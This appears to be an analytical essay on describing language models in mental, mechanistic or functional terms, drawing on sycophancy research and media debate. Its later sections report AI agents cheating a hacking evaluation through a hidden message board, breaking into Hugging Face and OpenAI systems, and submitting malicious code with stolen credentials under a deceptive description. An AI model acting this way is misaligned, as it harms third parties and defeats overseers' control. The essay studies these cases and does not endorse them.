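The best choice seems to depend on the belief. What the chatbot told Ana about the bridge helps predict its next reply to her but not its replies to Ben, so it makes sense to treat the two conversations as separate believers with different information. If the chatbot had told Ana that Lisbon is in Portugal and Ben that it is in Spain, and neither had said anything to prompt the difference, the fault would lie in something the two conversations share. A developer would then do better to treat the model as a single, inconsistent believer and try to retrain it.

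How we interpret some experiments depends on which entity has the belief. Yamin and colleagues found that the probabilities their models stated changed when a fresh conversation mentioned the stakes. This shows an unstable belief only if the same entity was the believer in both conversations. If each conversation has its own believer, two believers disagreed, and the instability is in how the model produces believers. When a model's choice contradicted the probability it had just stated in the same reply, there was a single, inconsistent believer under every candidate in the table.

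The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that separate instances of Mythos 5 often recognised signs of a real system in pieces of material from the incident. If beliefs belong to the model, the finding is fairly direct evidence of what the model could recognise during the attack. But if each run has its own beliefs, the finding shows what similar runs concluded from less text, and the run that uploaded the package may never have drawn that conclusion.

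## Proposed replacements for the human terms

Researchers who agree on which entity has a belief may still disagree about whether "belief" is the right word for what it has. Some would keep the human words but qualify them, and others would invent new ones. Still others would describe only the parts of the network, or only what people use the system to do.

One short exchange is enough to compare these proposals. A user tells a chatbot that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks it to confirm this. The chatbot says "Canberra" when nobody suggests an answer, but this time it agrees with the user. Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy. They also use the word for flattery, and it is itself the name of a human vice.

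The chatbot's agreement has at least two explanations in ordinary mental terms: it may have known the user was wrong and agreed in order to please, or the user may have persuaded it. If the user then asks for any mistake to be corrected, a chatbot that wanted to please should switch to "Canberra", while one that had been persuaded should still say "Sydney".

### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers would say that the chatbot has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that the capital is Canberra if one can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, as a theory of what belief is. Chalmers only stipulates the meaning of a new word, so his position, quasi-interpretivism, leaves open whether language models have beliefs.

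The main benefit of a term like "quasi-belief" is that people who disagree about whether language models have beliefs can still discuss their behaviour. Suppose a programmer wants to know which software library a coding agent will call, which may depend on whether the agent takes itself to be writing for Linux or Windows. A colleague who objects that language models have no beliefs can accept that this one quasi-believes it is writing for Linux, and the two can go on to discuss the library. Smolin and Wilder's results in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* suit this vocabulary because they concern only how well attributed beliefs predict a model's answers.

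One objection is that the prefix "quasi-" changes nothing, because attributing quasi-beliefs yields the same predictions as attributing beliefs in the interpretationist's sense. Anyone who found the original explanation empty should therefore find the new one empty too. Chalmers accepts that very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat quasi-believes that the flat occupies a certain space, and quasi-desires to cover it. This is a fair result for a stipulated term, but attributing a quasi-belief to a chatbot does not explain how the chatbot differs from the vacuum cleaner.

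Another worry is that the prefix lets people avoid a question they need to answer. A writer may start by using "quasi-belief" to leave the matter open and end by using it to mean "not a real belief", without having argued for that. The definition also relies on an "appropriate" scheme of interpretation, and in the hard cases, two schemes both seem appropriate. The chatbot that agreed with the user about Sydney may have quasi-believed that the user was wrong, or come to quasi-believe that the user was right, and the prefix doesn't help anyone choose between these explanations.

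Quasi-beliefs can also be very unstable, because telling a model to play a villain may reverse many of them at once. Chalmers replies that a core of consistent behaviour is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, and that a model lacks them where its behaviour is inconsistent. That is reasonable, but people who rely on a model need to know where the consistent core ends, and the vocabulary has no terms for that. Its main drawback is that it marks quasi-beliefs as different from human beliefs without specifying the differences.

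### Teaching a model a new word

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people need new words because humans and machines divide up the world differently. Its example is the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised expert players, and the program had presumably recognised a pattern for which they had no concept. Other researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people may be able to learn concepts they lack.

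Using an old word for a new concept encourages confirmation bias. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity matched human judgements of whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write $\text{sentiment}_M$, M for "machine", as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. McDermott had the same worry when he recommended giving a program's main loop a meaningless name instead of calling it UNDERSTAND, but Hewitt and colleagues intend their new words to be usable in sentences.

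To teach a model a new word, researchers add a token $w$ to its vocabulary. Like every other token, it needs an embedding, the list of numbers with which the network begins processing it. They then collect prompts $x$ that contain the new word, each with a response $y_c$ that shows the intended concept and a response $y_r$ that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding $E_w$:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

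The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the model favours $y_c$ over $y_r$. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. This is an advantage over retraining, which can change the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts.

In the first experiment, Google's Gemma model never met the requirement when asked to ensure that a response had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000. Hewitt and colleagues replaced "ensure" with a new word, trained on responses that did and didn't meet such limits. Many more responses then had the right length. The new word meant something like "actually ensure", since the prompt still gave the limits in ordinary numbers.

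The researchers used another new word to request varied answers, and tested it by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Someone who guesses at random has a 69% chance of finding the right number within ten tries, since $1 - (8/9)^{10} \approx 0.69$. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance even with 100 tries. With the word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and it needed far fewer tries.

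The researchers used these two words to teach the model something people wanted, and trained a third, $\text{good}_M$, to learn something about the model. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each request, and the word was trained on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not $\text{good}_M$", Gemma refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. The training had never used the word with "not". Gemma had often given refusals its lowest scores, so the reply reflected how it graded. But the average difference was small, with Gemma scoring its "extremely good" responses at 3.8 out of 5 and its "extremely not good" ones at 3.2.

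### Words that people cannot define

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked models to explain the words they had learned. They trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, on a small version of Gemma. They measured how much of the distance each word covered between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

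$$\frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{usual score}}$$

On a ten-point scale for flattery, for example, Gemma's usual score was 1.6 and the training examples scored 8.5. The new word raised Gemma's score by 103% of that difference, to about 8.7. The average across all seven concepts was 92%.

Gemma had seen no definition of any of these words, but it could still produce descriptions of them. It described answers of the kind produced by the "wrong answer" word as showing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". For each word, the researchers asked Gemma a series of questions about it and had a stronger model condense the replies into one instruction. They then tested whether Gemma behaved the same way when the instruction replaced the word. On average, these instructions covered 83% of the distance, nearly as much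 as the words themselves.

The check shows that a description has the right effect on a score, but not the right meaning. The instruction for wrong answers told Gemma, among other things, to reply with random words or strings of characters. It covered 127% of the distance, so the answers were even more wrong than the training examples. But someone who read the instruction would expect nonsense, and wouldn't learn what sort of mistakes the word originally stood for.

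Some of Gemma's explanations would mislead human readers. When asked for synonyms of a word that made it answer in one sentence, Gemma included "lack". When Hewitt and colleagues then asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median response from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because these models take it to mean brevity, a meaning people don't give it.

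A word can be useful in an explanation even if people can't define it. Most people learn "chair" from examples and couldn't define it well, and the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts without definitions. Someone has learned a concept if, after seeing examples, they can recognise new ones and say what else to expect of them. They can then use the concept to explain why the model produced one answer and not another. A person can type a word to get shorter answers without understanding it in this way. The results above measure how well words control a model. Showing that the words also explain its behaviour would take a different experiment, in which people studied examples of a word's effects and then predicted what the model would do with it in an unfamiliar request.

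Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary English may always be able to replace a new word, but point out that we would find it hard to talk about houses, let alone houseboats, if we had to describe a house each time. Their follow-up included a concept that has no short name, the property of being a response that a stronger model would find more probable. Gemma succeeded in producing such responses 28% of the time when given five examples, and 67% of the time when given a trained word. The word also worked in combination with words for "short" and "numerical". However, every word needs its own training examples, and somebody has to know which behaviour to collect examples of before there is a word for it.

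### Features, heads and circuits

Mechanistic terms, such as "feature" and "attention head", name parts of the network and what they do. A circuit is a set of such parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Several recent studies have used these terms to explain why models agree with users' mistakes.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, wanted to find out which parts of a network carry a user's opinion, and when. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) had examined how a user's opinion overrides what a model has learned. Chen and colleagues gave three models with 7 to 9 billion weights multiple-choice questions about science. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

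They ran each question with and without the opinion. Then they took the activations at the last position of the run without it and put them, one layer at a time, into the run with it. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for its original answer minus its score for the user's answer. The effect of replacing a layer is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

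If $\Delta$ is 4 without the opinion, $-2$ with it and 1 after the replacement, the recovery is $3/6$, so the replacement undoes half of the opinion's effect.

In the Llama model, recovery began to rise around layer 12. To test whether the model was simply choosing its answer at that point, the researchers made a version with no opinion and swapped the letters of two answers to change the correct letter. In that version, replacing a layer had almost no effect before layer 17. The user's opinion therefore reached the last position several layers before the model retrieved an answer, and influenced what it retrieved.

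In Llama, a few attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. When Chen and colleagues switched them off, most of the false agreement disappeared, while accuracy on questions without an opinion fell only slightly. In the other two models, more heads carried the opinion.

When the user described the answer without using any of its words, calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as before, so the heads weren't just copying a letter. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", just four of the ten were the same. Some of the others carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also found a small group of heads that drew more on the user's words of disagreement just before the model answered again.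 Adjusting these heads made the model change its answer less often.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) looked for directions in a model's activations that corresponded to agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. In the early layers of one Qwen model, the two kinds of agreement lay along almost the same direction. By layer 25 they were nearly at right angles, and praise had its own direction throughout. Adding or subtracting one direction changed the corresponding behaviour and left the others nearly as they were. The explanation "it wants to please the user" wouldn't lead anyone to expect this separation. In a person, a habit of agreeing and a habit of flattering might well have the same cause, and treating that cause would reduce both. The phrase also applies equally well to a model that repeats a suggested answer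 and to one that abandons its own answer under pressure.

These explanations take a lot of work and cover very little. The experiments by Chen and colleagues concern factual questions with one stated opinion, and nobody knows whether the same parts are responsible in a long conversation or a much larger model. Users can't look inside a commercial chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that a complete map of a network would help much, even if someone could make one, since biologists have had the full wiring diagram of a small worm for years and still can't explain all its behaviour.

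### Human labels on network parts

Researchers can also reintroduce human terms when they name mechanistic findings. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. The attention heads that responded most strongly to false statements were largely the same ones that responded when a user stated a false opinion. When Pandey silenced these heads in a small Gemma model, its rate of agreement with users' errors rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these models register the error and agree anyway.

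The paper defines "lying" as a signal in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, and says explicitly that this isn't a claim about intent. A reader who sees only the title will assume it means something much closer to human lying. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, call this practice glosslighting. A writer uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, the audience takes it in the familiar sense, and the writer can retreat to the technical definition when someone objects. Glosslighting doesn't require an intention to deceive. They give the example of an influential paper on chain of thought, which leaves open whether the network is "actually" reasoning but says in its title that the technique elicits reasoning.

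The word "know" also goes beyond Pandey's evidence. If the model can classify statements as true or false just as well without these heads, it must have some other way of distinguishing them. "Heads that help the model resist a user's error" would fit the experiment about as well as "a signal that the statement is wrong". Chen and colleagues' term, "opinion heads", is safer because it refers to the user's opinion, and the user does have one.

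The term "quasi-belief" avoids some of the problems LaCroix and colleagues complain about, because the prefix reminds readers each time that the word has a technical sense. But the prefix is tiresome to repeat, and a writer who drops it after the first page is again using a familiar word with a special definition.

Replacing one human word with another doesn't help. Some writers prefer "confabulation" or "bullshit" to "hallucination" for a model's false statements, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* observes that these words bring metaphors of their own. "Confabulation" implies a faulty memory, and "bullshit" implies indifference to the truth.

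### Describing what people use a system for

The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Nanna Inie want to remove human terms for AI altogether. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026), they recommend asking who is using a system and for what. They say a model should be called "good for" some purpose rather than "good at" something, which suggests that it has skills. Their later list, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026), gives substitutes for many common terms. "Speech recognition" becomes "automatic transcription", a "goal" becomes a "success condition", an "answer" becomes an "output", and a chatbot becomes a "conversation simulator". The list also replaces the statement that ChatGPT assisted some students with the statement that the students used ChatGPT.

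For some tools the new wording is clearly better. "Automatic transcription" describes what people will get without suggesting that the software understood the speaker. Using people as the subject of the sentence also makes it harder to overlook who built a system and who chose to rely on it. Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, wants to go a little further and say "AI products" instead of "AI tools", as a reminder that companies sell them for profit.

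Bender and Inie admit that the substitutes can be clunky and long, but think this may be useful if it makes people consider what the technology does. A bigger problem is that some of the substitutes lose distinctions that the old words made. Bender and Inie would replace "hallucination" with "undesirable output", but that term also covers insults and overly long recipes, which have different causes from invented references. They say that desirable and undesirable outputs don't differ fundamentally within the system, only for the people who interpret them. Work by Vennemeyer and colleagues counts against this, because the models they studied processed agreement with a false claim differently from agreement with a true one, even though both repeated what the user had said.

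Replacing the human terms works best when a person asks for something and gets it a moment later, and loses more of the explanation when an agent works alone for hours. Bender and Inie suggest calling an AI agent a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". In those terms, Anthropic's staff used a manipulator, Mythos 5, for a hacking exercise and connected it to the internet by mistake, and its output included commands that put a malicious package on a public registry. This description is accurate, and it places responsibility with the company more firmly than "the model believed it was in a simulation" does. But nobody was using Mythos 5 to attack real systems, so knowing what its operators wanted from the exercise doesn't explain why it uploaded the package.

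In functional terms, one can still report that certain changes Anthropic made to the input changed the output, but it is harder to say what those changes had in common. They were all signs that the network was real, and calling them "signs" assumes that something in the system could treat them as evidence. Without that idea, an engineer has only a list of inputs that changed the output and can't guess what a new one would do.

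"Success condition" has a similar gap. In CoinRun, the success condition was to reach the coin, but the agent trained with coins at the far right had learned to run to the far right. Developers can use the new term for what they rewarded, but they need another word, such as "goal", for what the agent was heading for. Bender and Inie could fairly answer that the people who start an agent are responsible for whatever it does. But those people have to predict what it will do, so they need words for the agent's behaviour as well as for their own purposes.

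### One reply in five vocabularies

Each row describes the chatbot's reply about Sydney in a different vocabulary. The new word, "velk", is imaginary, but researchers could train a word like it on pairs of replies, one accepting a user's mistake and the other correcting it. The mechanistic row assumes that this chatbot works like the models that Chen and colleagues studied.

| Vocabulary | Why the chatbot said "Sydney" | What one might change |
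|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mental words | It knew the answer but wanted to please the user, or the user persuaded it | Tell it that the user wants to be corrected |
| Quasi-beliefs | It quasi-believed "Canberra" but quasi-desired to please, or it came to quasi-believe "Sydney" | The same |
| A new word | It gave a velk answer | Ask for an answer that isn't velk |
| Mechanistic terms | Opinion heads carried the user's answer forward, and later heads retrieved it instead of "Canberra" | Switch off the opinion heads |
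| Functional wording | The user entered a false claim into a conversation simulator, and the output repeated it | Enter the question without suggesting an answer, or use an atlas |

The obvious alternative to saying that the chatbot wants to please the user is saying that it tends to repeat whatever answer the user suggests. Both descriptions predict the reply about Sydney equally well. The desire would be worth mentioning when predicting new behaviour if the chatbot corrected users who asked for correction, because a tendency to repeat their answers doesn't predict that. A quasi-desire to please predicts the same behaviour as a desire to please.

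More specific mental terms might explain behaviour better. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons, one because it seeks approval and the other because it avoids conflict. The first should flatter users who have said nothing wrong, while the second should give way when a user objects. But these are still human motives, and the findings about praise and agreement suggest that models' behaviour may not divide up in the same way.

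Mechanistic terms make the most precise predictions, but mostly about what will happen if researchers alter the network. A user can't tell from them whether the chatbot will also give way on questions about history, or to someone who sounds unsure. The functional description predicts little beyond a general risk that the output will repeat what the user puts in. "Velk" would predict more than that only if people could learn from examples which situations produce velk answers.

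The mechanistic account has the clearest advantage in deciding what to change, but only for people who have access to the network and know exactly what each part does. Switching off the heads identified by Chen and colleagues made models agree less, but switching off those identified by Pandey made a model agree more. An engineer who knew only that both sets were "involved in sycophancy" could easily increase it by switching off the wrong ones. At 70 billion weights, switching off the heads Pandey identified no longer had a reliable effect, probably because other parts of the network could do the same work.

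Developers can also reduce false agreement without any such account. Pandey used only examples of the behaviour to train two models to prefer replies that resisted the user's errors, which cut sycophancy by 93% in one and 46% in the other. The signal that distinguished true from false opinions stayed about as readable as before. The mechanistic vocabulary was necessary to find out that this part of the network had not changed along with the behaviour.

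A trained word would be a more convenient control than either, because a user could include it in one request and leave it out of the next. The functional description suggests the only remedy that needs no technical work, which is to ask "What is the capital of Australia?" without mentioning Sydney.

The vocabularies differ most in what else they lead people to conclude. If a colleague knew that Canberra was the capital and said "Sydney" to please us, we would think her insincere and trust her less about everything. We would also assume she had the right answer in mind. The evidence is mixed on whether models do too. In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, the heads that retrieve an answer carried the user's answer instead of the correct one, which looks more like having been misled. After the question "Are you sure?", several heads did carry the correct answer while the model was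 giving it up, which looks more like insincerity. Pandey's results also suggest that something in the network registers the mistake. No single mental description fits all of these cases, and readers can't tell from the prefix "quasi" which of the usual conclusions to drop.

"Velk" would carry no such associations at first, but it might acquire them as soon as someone asked the model what the word meant and it answered that velk replies try to make the user happy. "The opinion heads carried the user's answer" is safe to repeat, unlike "the lying circuit was active". Bender and Inie's wording removes any suggestion of insincerity, since nobody suspects a conversation simulator of flattering them. However, it could lead people to assume, mistakenly, that nothing inside the system distinguishes true claims from false ones, and that looking for a warning signal there is therefore pointless.

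## How mental language affects readers, and the 2026 dispute over it

A claim that certain words mislead people is partly a claim about readers, which researchers can test. The simplest test is to describe the same system in two ways and see whether people respond differently.

### Wording and trust

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented 16 products, including a personal assistant, a legal adviser and a delivery vehicle. They wrote two short pitches for each, one with human terms and one without. The human terms included words for thinking, such as "know" and "believe", and words for acting, such as "choose". They grouped the products into eight pairs, each containing two products of the same general kind. In each pair, one product, selected at random for each participant, was described in human terms and the other was not. Participants chose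 the product they would trust more for their own use, or the one they thought would give better output.

Across two studies with 954 people, describing a product in human terms made almost no difference to how often people picked it. They picked the product described that way in 2,544 of 4,985 choices about their own use (51.0%) and in 50.9% of choices about output, and neither figure differed significantly from half. With that many choices, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, or somewhat more because each person made several choices, so a large overall effect on this measure is unlikely. The result is more credible because two of the researchers, Inie and Bender, campaign against human terms for AI, and readers might have expected them to find the opposite.

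The exceptions came in the first study, where people preferred recommendation systems and personal assistants when the pitch used words for thinking, and preferred drones when the pitch avoided words for acting. When the team swapped the kinds of wording between products, people still preferred personal assistants described in human terms, now with words for acting, but the preference for drones described without human terms disappeared. The type of product therefore seems to have mattered more than the type of word. Because the team made dozens of comparisons, however, chance alone would produce a few differences like these.

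One limit of the design is that participants compared two different products, so many of their reasons had nothing to do with wording. One said they would trust AI more to transport goods than to transport people. Others distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less harm. The studies also didn't measure whether participants thought a product had intentions or would blame it when something went wrong, and neither is the same as trusting it.

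How a system speaks may affect people differently from how others describe it. Michelle Cohn and colleagues studied the effects of a chatbot's speech in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), in which 2,165 people used a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system". Some only read its answers, while others also heard them. Hearing the answers made people see the chatbot as more human and rate its information as more accurate. The use of "I" raised the accuracy ratings in only one of the contexts tested.

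### Counting human words

Shevlin and Halina had the impression in 2019 that psychological words were spreading through AI research. Myra Cheng and colleagues measured something close to this in *AnthroScore* (2024). They hid the name of a system in a sentence and had a language model estimate which pronouns would fit the gap:

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he, she, …})}{P(\text{it, its, …})}$$

A score of zero means human and non-human pronouns fit equally well, and a higher score means the rest of the sentence describes the system more like a person. The average score of research papers rose over 15 years, and papers about language models scored highest. News headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on.

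This method has an advantage over counting words from a list, because human terms can be easy to miss. Bender and Inie point out that someone who writes that ChatGPT "struggles" with a task, or that they had to "coax" an answer out of it, implies that it has emotions. But the score doesn't distinguish a justified description from an unjustified one. "The agent apologised and deleted the file" might score high even if the log contains both the apology and the deletion.

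For the events of summer 2026, there are only impressions, not measurements. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* judged that national media had mostly adopted the framing of OpenAI's first announcement, citing, for example, a headline in which the company's technology "acted on its own". WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* has the same style. These headlines are too few to show how common the style was.

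### One incident in several vocabularies

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat on the test. Hundreds of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and agents also got into parts of OpenAI's own systems.

On 26 August, OpenAI published one report, and investigators from the AI model evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research published another. Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story for a general audience in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026). He described three successive secret AI civilizations and a "conspiracy" that humans barely noticed. He called one agent the Philip of Macedon of the second civilization, and its successor Alexander the Great.

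The company and the investigators used mental words too. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent searches another company's system "hoping" to find a solution there. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarised the investigators' findings and wrote that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The three accounts describe the same events as follows:

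| | Patel | OpenAI | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents as a group | "civilizations", an "underground brotherhood" | a "swarm", an "ecosystem" | a "collective", in quotation marks |
| Finding the message board | They became "giddy with excitement" | One left a request for help and others "discovered it" | More than 50 agents posted within a few hours |
| Why they carried on once they had the answers | They "assumed" that a competent test would check for cheating | They "believed" that the answer alone was "insufficient" | They were "mistakenly concerned" that the scorer would fail them |
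| OpenAI's part | It "seems to have gotten lazy" about checking for cheating | Its leaders didn't grasp the significance of early signs | The effectiveness of safeguards was outside the agreed scope |

All three attribute the agents' persistence to a false belief, and this is the most useful mental description in any of them. Within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task, yet they kept working for days. They believed, from what they had read, that the test also checked how a solver reached the answer, but OpenAI's version didn't. Anyone who described the agents only as software that seeks a high score would have expected them to submit their answers and stop.

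The obvious check is to tell agents how the scoring really works and see whether they stop. The outside investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had made the model behind most of the activity inaccessible. Readers noted this in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a copy of the summary on the forum LessWrong.

### Objections and replies

The neuroscientist Anil Seth called Patel's account "dangerously misleading". Wright (2026) reports in *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* that Seth thought Patel's language could draw attention away from OpenAI's lax security and testing, and could lead people to conclude that the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) endorsed Seth's criticism in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. He found Patel's essay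 well written and compelling, but thought it mixed sound material with nonsense so thoroughly that readers couldn't tell them apart.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, had objected to such language before Patel's essay appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, had written that the agents showed "self-sacrificing altruistic behavior" towards the swarm. Kasirzadeh answered that AI safety needs to stay scientifically and philosophically rigorous, and should therefore stop using words such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide" to describe an agent shutting down.

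Patel replied in an addendum, which Wright quotes, that the same behaviour in an alien species would justify the word "civilization". Patel saw no value in refusing to speak of intention and motivation when the behaviour "is impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

Others made a more general case. Henry Shevlin, Kasirzadeh's colleague at Google DeepMind, wrote of "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". Shevlin argued that people who think of these systems only as tools will expect them to be more passive and less intelligent than they are. In 2019, Shevlin and a co-author had urged care with rich psychological terms. The two positions are compatible, since a word can be too rich for a network that watches a grid but suitable for agents that divide up work among themselves. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon wrote that picturing "guys living in computers" would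 probably prepare people better for the future than the alternative.

In *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, Hurley (2026) looked for a pattern in who took which side. One commentator had suggested that Google staff treat AI as ordinary technology while Anthropic staff humanise it. Shevlin and Kasirzadeh are a counterexample, and at OpenAI, Roon disagreed with the chief executive, Sam Altman, who calls AI a tool. Hurley concluded that nothing reliably predicts which side a researcher will take.

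### The Associated Press guidance

On 23 September the Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, posted that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." It told journalists to avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* quotes the accompanying advice to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect.

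AP had already announced similar guidance in 2023. Meir's summary, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, tells writers to avoid giving AI systems human characteristics or gendered pronouns, and to remember that the people who build them have their own biases and aims. The older entry, which a university guide reproduces as AP Stylebook's *AI*, explains that the systems lack thoughts and feelings but can give the impression of having them. In May 2026 AP also added an entry on the AI agent, which describes such agents as designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*). Under both rules, a reporter can write that an agent acted autonomously, but not that it wanted anything.

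*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected the reactions. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that AIs clearly do think and understand, and that a definition of thinking must be flawed if it excludes systems able to solve famous mathematical problems. Shevlin noted that an AP film review had said the fictional robot Optimus Prime mourns and loves. Shevlin argued that people use mental words all the time without meaning them literally, and that a style guide should be able to distinguish using a word from believing that it literally applies. All three critics work for companies that sell AI, which is a reason to examine their arguments carefully but doesn't refute them.

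AP's sentence treats four verbs alike, though they need different evidence. Whether a system feels anything is a question about consciousness, but "want" can mean much less. In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, Cheung quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who uses "want" for "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". It would be hard to deny that OpenAI's agents wanted a passing grade in that sense. AP could have given the same practical advice without the sentence, because a reporter can say what a system did and who built it without deciding whether it understands.

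### Whether the words go beyond the evidence

Kasirzadeh's objection is about accuracy, so it may hold for some words and not others. For example, Greenblatt reports that agents recruited "sacrificial" agents to end their runs early so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. A sacrifice ordinarily means giving up something one values. But one reader of the full report noted in the *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* discussion that the recruiters approached agents that had nearly used up their budgets, or that considered themselves "poisoned", meaning that they expected the scorer to disqualify them. Such agents had little to give up, so researchers could test whether "sacrifice" is accurate by checking how often agents with plenty of budget and a good chance of passing volunteered. The investigators' roughly 1,300 transcripts might contain enough cases.

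"Civilization" suggests that the agents handed something down to their successors. OpenAI's repairs wiped the first message board, so agents on the second couldn't read it. What did carry over was probably in the weights, which makes it more like an acquired habit than a tradition. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common over a training run that contributed to the model, and Patel explains that training had rewarded it.

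The evidence for "giddy with excitement" is that agents wrote things like "OH MY GOD!" when they found the board. Like other human-sounding talk from a language model, this is weak evidence of the state it expresses. It is also unclear how typical the outbursts were. One of the investigators said in the same forum discussion that excitement seemed common, but that they had been more likely to read the moments when agents made large advances and hadn't studied emotional language systematically. It would be easy to count such words in a random sample of transcripts.

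Mild language can also misrepresent the evidence. The agents left more than 70,000 messages, and the investigators relied on OpenAI's own models to read much of the material. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking description. The model that summarised the transcript used neutral language that didn't make clear this was malicious and deceptive, and a reader would have learned more from the word "deceived".

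### Whether the words move blame

Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argued that talk of a civilization distracts from the human failures at OpenAI. The economist Christian Catalini denied that the model wanted to escape and told readers to "follow the money", because companies in a race have strong incentives to neglect security. Navaroli, the columnist who defended AP's guidance in Columbia Journalism Review, had argued in 2024 that humanising AI products removes accountability for flaws that people designed into them.

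Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, answers that if overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, people could blame OpenAI without denying that the interns have minds. The comparison shows that a human-like description doesn't logically excuse the company. But the critics' claim is mainly psychological, that readers may excuse the company anyway, as people sometimes do when a firm blames a junior employee.

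The published accounts give the critics only limited support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the models as "exploiting security flaws and breaking out", and said in the same sentence that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. Patel, the main target of the criticism, called AI training "kinda sloppy" and blamed OpenAI for setting impossible tasks. Technical language can also leave people out, as in "The sandbox failed", which contains no mental words but doesn't mention any employees.

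Words about motives can even direct attention to the company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask which "motives" drove such behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. An investigator who asks why the agents were so persistent soon comes to OpenAI's decision to train them that way.

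To settle the psychological claim, an experiment would need to give readers the same incident in different words and ask them to divide the blame. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, provides evidence from a different setting that wording can matter. The study described an AI art system to people as either an agent or a tool. The wording changed how human-like they thought the system was, which affected how they treated the artists and engineers involved. The effect might be smaller or larger for news stories about AI, since these involve blame for a crime rather than credit for a picture, and readers already know that a rich company built the system. Still, this study is a better reason to take the worry seriously than anything in the trust experiments.

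### Whether the words invite moral concern too early

Seth's other worry depends on two claims: that mental language makes people more inclined to think AI systems are conscious, and that the systems aren't conscious. Goedecke disputes the second claim and argues that nobody knows whether they are, in which case some concern might be reasonable.

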